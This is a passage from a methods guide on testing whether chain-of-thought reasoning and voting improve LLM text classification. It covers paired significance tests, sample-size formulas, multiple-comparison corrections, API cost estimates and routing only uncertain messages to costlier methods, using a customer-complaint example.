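A model that checks its work and reconsiders within one long answer may already correct some of the errors that voting would remove. It is therefore unclear whether voting still improves accuracy, and there is little direct evidence on labelling.

The clearest evidence for combining several answers from reasoning models is the gain from three runs of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 in *Rating Roulette*, mentioned earlier. Jayarao and colleagues combined several answers only with reasoning switched off. For judging pairs, this tripled the computation and raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas a single answer with reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less computation.

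How much voting can add depends on how often the label changes between runs. If there are two labels and the model gives the right one with probability *p* on a particular text, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). By the earlier formula, three votes change expected accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is never more than half of that disagreement rate. If two runs give different labels on 2% of texts, then regardless of how long the reasoning is, three votes can raise or lower expected accuracy by at most 1 point, and no number of votes can change it by more than 2 points.

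Another use for a second call is to show the model its first answer and ask it to reconsider. *AstroAlertBench* tried this on 35 low-rated items per model. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 51% to 80% with reasoning on, and from 37% to 80% with it off, without any correct answers becoming wrong. GPT-5.4 with reasoning corrected six answers but changed three correct ones to wrong ones.

Opus's result looks too good, since 80% is far above its accuracy on the full set. The researchers say they didn't reveal the correct class, but their example prompt contains a "target_class" field and a file path that includes the class name. If the other prompts had the same fields, the models could have copied the answer, so these gains are not reliable evidence that a second look helps.

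## Testing whether reasoning or voting pays on a given task

The effect of reasoning varies so much with the model, prompt and dataset that published results can't show whether it will help on a new task. Users can find out by testing the candidate methods on a sample of their own texts. This section uses the example of a company that wants to find the complaints among its customer messages.

### The definition and the labelled texts

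The company should first write down what counts as a complaint, including awkward cases such as a polite question about a late parcel. Two people then separately label a random sample of real messages. Their disagreements show where the definition is unclear. Once they have settled these and revised the definition, every prompt in the test should include it.

Next, the company divides the labelled messages into a development set and a test set. It uses the development set to write prompts, pick solved examples and choose thresholds, and does not use the test set until the methods are final. All messages from one customer should go into the same set, because near-copies in both would make the test too easy.

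Measuring recall on a rare label requires a larger test sample. If 5% of messages are complaints, 1,000 test messages contain about 50. A measured recall of 80% on 50 complaints has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Halving that margin requires 200 complaints, or about 4,000 messages.

### Baselines without reasoning

The simplest baseline gives every text the most common label. The next is a direct prompt with the full definition, and the third is the same prompt with a few solved examples.

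If the model returns label probabilities, the company can also use the development set to choose a decision threshold. This can correct label skew at no extra cost per message.

A small fine-tuned classifier is also worth including in the test if there is enough labelled data. Schmitt and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. One comparison across 13 datasets found that prompted large models sometimes matched or beat fine-tuned smaller ones at judging sentiment towards particular features. Another found that lightly fine-tuned medium-sized models could do better than prompting on fine-grained sentiment.

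Skipping the few-shot baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. The table shows macro F1 for Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets Guo and colleagues tested.

| Prompt | News topics, no examples | News topics, four examples | Question types, no examples | Question types, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.3 | 86.0 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| CoT | 83.9 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 85.9 |
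| Effect of reasoning | +5.6 | −1.0 | −5.9 | +7.6 |

When the prompt has no examples, reasoning seems to help with classifying news topics and hurt with classifying question types. Once examples are added, it seems to no longer help with the first or hurt with the second. A test of reasoning therefore needs prompts with and without reasoning, each tried with and without examples, or at least a direct prompt with the same examples as the reasoning prompt.

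### Adding reasoning, then votes

The reasoning prompt should differ from the direct prompt only in asking for reasoning. Guo and colleagues came close to this in their main tests by adding "Let's think step by step" to a shared template. If the prompts include solved examples, both should use the same texts and labels in the same order, with reasoning added only in the reasoning prompt. For a model with built-in reasoning, the company can keep the prompt the same and change only the reasoning setting.

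To test voting, the company samples ten reasoning paths for each text and saves them all. The average accuracy of the individual paths estimates the accuracy of a single chain of thought. Comparing it with the accuracy of votes among the same paths shows how much voting adds. If the votes came from a separate run, the prompt or label parsing could also differ, as probably happened in Schmitt and colleagues' study.

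The saved paths can also be used to estimate the accuracy of smaller votes. Suppose seven of the ten paths for a two-label text end in the right label. Of the 120 ways to choose three paths from the ten, 98 give the right label a majority. The estimated accuracy on this text is 70% for one path and 82% for a vote over three. Averaging these estimates over all the texts shows how accuracy changes with the number of paths in the vote, without more calls to the model.

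Outputs with no valid label count as errors, so the company should also check how much of any gain comes from having fewer of them. If the direct prompt returned no valid label for 15 of the texts that only reasoning gets right, fixing the output format might be cheaper than using reasoning.

### Comparing two methods on the same texts

Suppose the direct prompt labels 800 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the reasoning prompt labels 820. The prompts are both right or both wrong on 940 messages. Of the other 60, the reasoning prompt alone is right on 40 and the direct prompt alone is right on 20.

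The gain is 2 points. To estimate its uncertainty, score each message +1 if only reasoning is right, −1 if only direct prompting is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02 and its standard error is

√((0.06 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.0077

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so it runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

This is a paired comparison because it uses both results for each message. An analyst with only the totals, 80% and 82%, would have to treat them as coming from separate samples, which gives an interval from −1.4 to 5.4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it requires no more data, though it does require a saved result for every message.

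McNemar's test uses only the 60 messages on which the methods differ. If both methods were equally good, each of these messages would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then be about 1.4%. This probability is the *p*-value, and it is below the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The bootstrap can give an interval for the difference in macro F1, where the standard-error formula above doesn't apply because macro F1 is not an average of scores for individual texts. A program draws 1,000 messages at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both methods' labels with each message and calculates the difference in macro F1 between the methods. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form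 the interval.

For accuracy, the bootstrap would give nearly the same interval as the formula. One draw might contain 37 messages that only reasoning classifies correctly and 24 that only direct prompting does, for a gain of 1.3 points. Another draw might give a gain of 2.6.

Both methods assume that the texts are independent. Ten messages from one customer provide less information than ten from different people. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling customers, each with all their messages, instead of single messages.

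*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free Python library for these calculations. It runs paired tests and bootstraps, including bootstraps by group, from a table with a row for each text and model.

### What kind of gain it is

A statistically significant gain in accuracy may still come from a change in how often the model uses each label. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 messages are complaints:

| Prompt | Complaints found | Other messages labelled correctly | Total correct |
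|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 270 of 300 (90%) | 530 of 700 (76%) | 800 |
| Reasoning | 256 of 300 (85%) | 564 of 700 (81%) | 820 |

With reasoning, the model answered "complaint" less often, so it made fewer false alarms but missed more complaints. Its d′, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, was about 2.0 with direct prompting and 1.9 with reasoning, so there is no sign that reasoning made it better at telling complaints from other messages. A higher threshold on the direct prompt's probabilities might match the accuracy of reasoning for less money.

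To check this, the company should compare reasoning with a direct prompt whose threshold gives the same number of false alarms.

### How many texts the test needs

The number of texts needed depends on the size of the gain and on how often the methods differ in correctness. For labels that are either right or wrong, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *d* is the fraction of texts on which only one method is right and *δ* is the true gain. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the test would detect a gain of this size four times out of five.

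| Texts on which only one method is right | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,170 | 180 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

At the 6% rate in the example, a test on 1,000 messages would miss a true gain of 2 points about a quarter of the time. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 4,700 messages. Many published differences between methods are no larger than this, and the test sets often contain fewer than 1,000 texts.

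The company can estimate *d* from the development set before deciding how many test messages to label. If labelling a message takes ten seconds, one person needs about 13 hours to label 4,700 of them, so the company may decide that a 1-point gain isn't worth detecting.

### Repeated runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's answers changing between runs, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test texts. Repeating the test on the same texts reveals only the prediction noise.

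The plus-or-minus figures in many papers therefore understate how much a result could change on new texts. Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.13% ± 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini with a direct prompt on 784 irony tweets. The 0.26 is the standard deviation over repeated runs, but the standard error from having only 784 tweets is about 1.7 points, more than six times as large.

Averaging over runs can still make a comparison more precise. Suppose half of the variance in the complaint example comes from prediction noise. If each method were run five times and the results averaged for each message, detecting a 1-point gain would take about 2,800 messages instead of 4,700. Extra runs usually cost less than extra human labels. The five results for a message count as one observation, so five runs on 1,000 messages don't provide 5,000 independent tests.

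Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On a coding test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing or averaging, but only by 2 to 4 points with both. Labelling tasks may gain less from averaging, especially when the model gives the same label on nearly every run.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. At a temperature of zero, a model can become right every time on a text it labels correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature, and wrong every time on one it labels correctly 40% of the time. Repeated runs then agree, but the results depend more on which texts are in the test. Miller advises testing at the temperature the user intends to use.

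### Trying many prompts

Every prompt tried on the test set is another chance to get a good score by luck. Suppose the company tries 20 reasoning prompts that are all exactly as accurate as the direct prompt, and each differs from it on 6% of the messages. If the differences are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 1.4 points better on average. The company should therefore choose a prompt on the development set and run only that one on the final test.

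If several prompts reach the test set, Holm's correction adjusts for the number of comparisons. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. If the reasoning prompt in the example were the best of five, its *p*-value of 0.014 would exceed the threshold of 0.01. Schmitt and colleagues, who made 40 comparisons with a baseline, acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

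The correction can matter even with a large test set. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

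Choosing prompts freely is riskier when the labels feed into a further analysis, such as whether complaints rose after a price change. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Even without deliberate selection, the strongest models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses.

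Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. They also found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for analyses that combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. A small hand-labelled sample may therefore be safer than 100,000 automatic labels for a question about a whole collection of texts, though it can miss small effects.

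### The cost of 100,000 labels

Suppose each call has 300 input tokens, 250 for the instructions and 50 for the message. A label takes 5 output tokens, and the reasoning adds 150. The table uses standard prices from late 2026. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top public model at $8 and $40.

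| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 million | 0.5 million | $3.25 | $65 | Not available |
| Reasoning | 30 million | 15.5 million | $10.75 | $215 | $860 |
| Ten votes | 300 million | 155 million | $107.50 | $2,150 | $8,600 |

Reasoning costs about 3.3 times as much as direct prompting, and ten votes cost 33 times as much. With two labels, nine votes would be as accurate as ten and cost 10% less. Claude Fable 5.2 has no price for direct prompting because its reasoning can't be switched off, and that reasoning may be much longer than 150 tokens. At 1,500 tokens per message, one answer from any of these models would cost more than half as much as ten short votes.

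A more useful figure is the cost of each additional correct label. A 2-point gain on 100,000 messages is 2,000 more correct labels. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning adds $150 to the bill, or 7.5 cents per additional correct label. Across the interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points, that cost ranges from about 30 cents down to 4. If ten votes gained another half a point, they would add 500 correct labels for $1,935, or nearly $4 each, which is probably more than it would cost to have a person check a message.

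With GPT-6 Luna, reasoning adds only $7.50, far less than it would cost to label enough messages for a careful test. For a one-off job of this size, the main reason to test is to avoid a method that makes the labels worse.

Reasoning adds a smaller percentage to the bill when the prompt is long. A 5,000-token policy in the instructions adds $1,000 to the Sonnet bill for 100,000 messages, whether or not the model reasons. Providers discount text that stays the same from call to call. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to reread it on this model, which would reduce the $1,000 to just over $100.

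Jobs that can wait are cheaper too. Anthropic halves its prices for batches it processes in the background. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

### Sending only uncertain texts to the costly method

The company could label every message with a direct prompt and use chain of thought or voting only where the direct label is uncertain. With GPT-6 Luna, sending 20% of the messages to ten votes would cost $3.25 + 0.20 × $107.50 = $24.75, which is 77% less than voting on every message. Sending 20% to a single chain of thought would cost $5.40, compared with $10.75 for sending every message.

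Guo and colleagues recommend using reasoning selectively, but they did not test a way to choose which texts to use it on. The probability of the direct label is an obvious candidate, since it is usually less extreme than the probability after reasoning. If the model doesn't return probabilities, the company could compare the labels from two differently worded direct prompts and treat disagreement as uncertainty.

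Two checks on labelled messages show whether the signal is useful. The first is whether errors are concentrated in the least certain messages. In the example, the direct prompt misclassifies 200 of 1,000 messages, so the 200 least certain would include about 40 errors if the signal were worthless. If they include 110, the signal is informative, but the other 90 errors are in messages rated more certain and would never be sent to the more expensive method.

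The second check is whether the costly method corrects those errors. Suppose the gain reflects better reading this time, with higher recall for both classes, and the 60 messages on which the methods differ divide as follows:

| Messages | Errors corrected by reasoning | Correct labels lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 least certain | 34 | 9 | +25 |
| Other 800 | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 20 | +20 |

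Using reasoning only on the uncertain messages gains 2.5 points, compared with 2 points for using it on every message. Sending a random 20% of messages to the reasoning prompt would gain about 0.4 points. The 0.5-point advantage over using reasoning on every message depends on a split of 11 to 6 among the other 800 messages, which could easily be chance. A stronger reason to use selective reasoning here is its similar gain at half the cost.

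The company should choose the 20% cut-off on the development set and confirm the result on the test set. Once the system is in use, a person should label a small random sample of the messages handled without the costly method. A new product could bring a kind of complaint that the model confidently mislabels, and the system would not flag those messages as uncertain.
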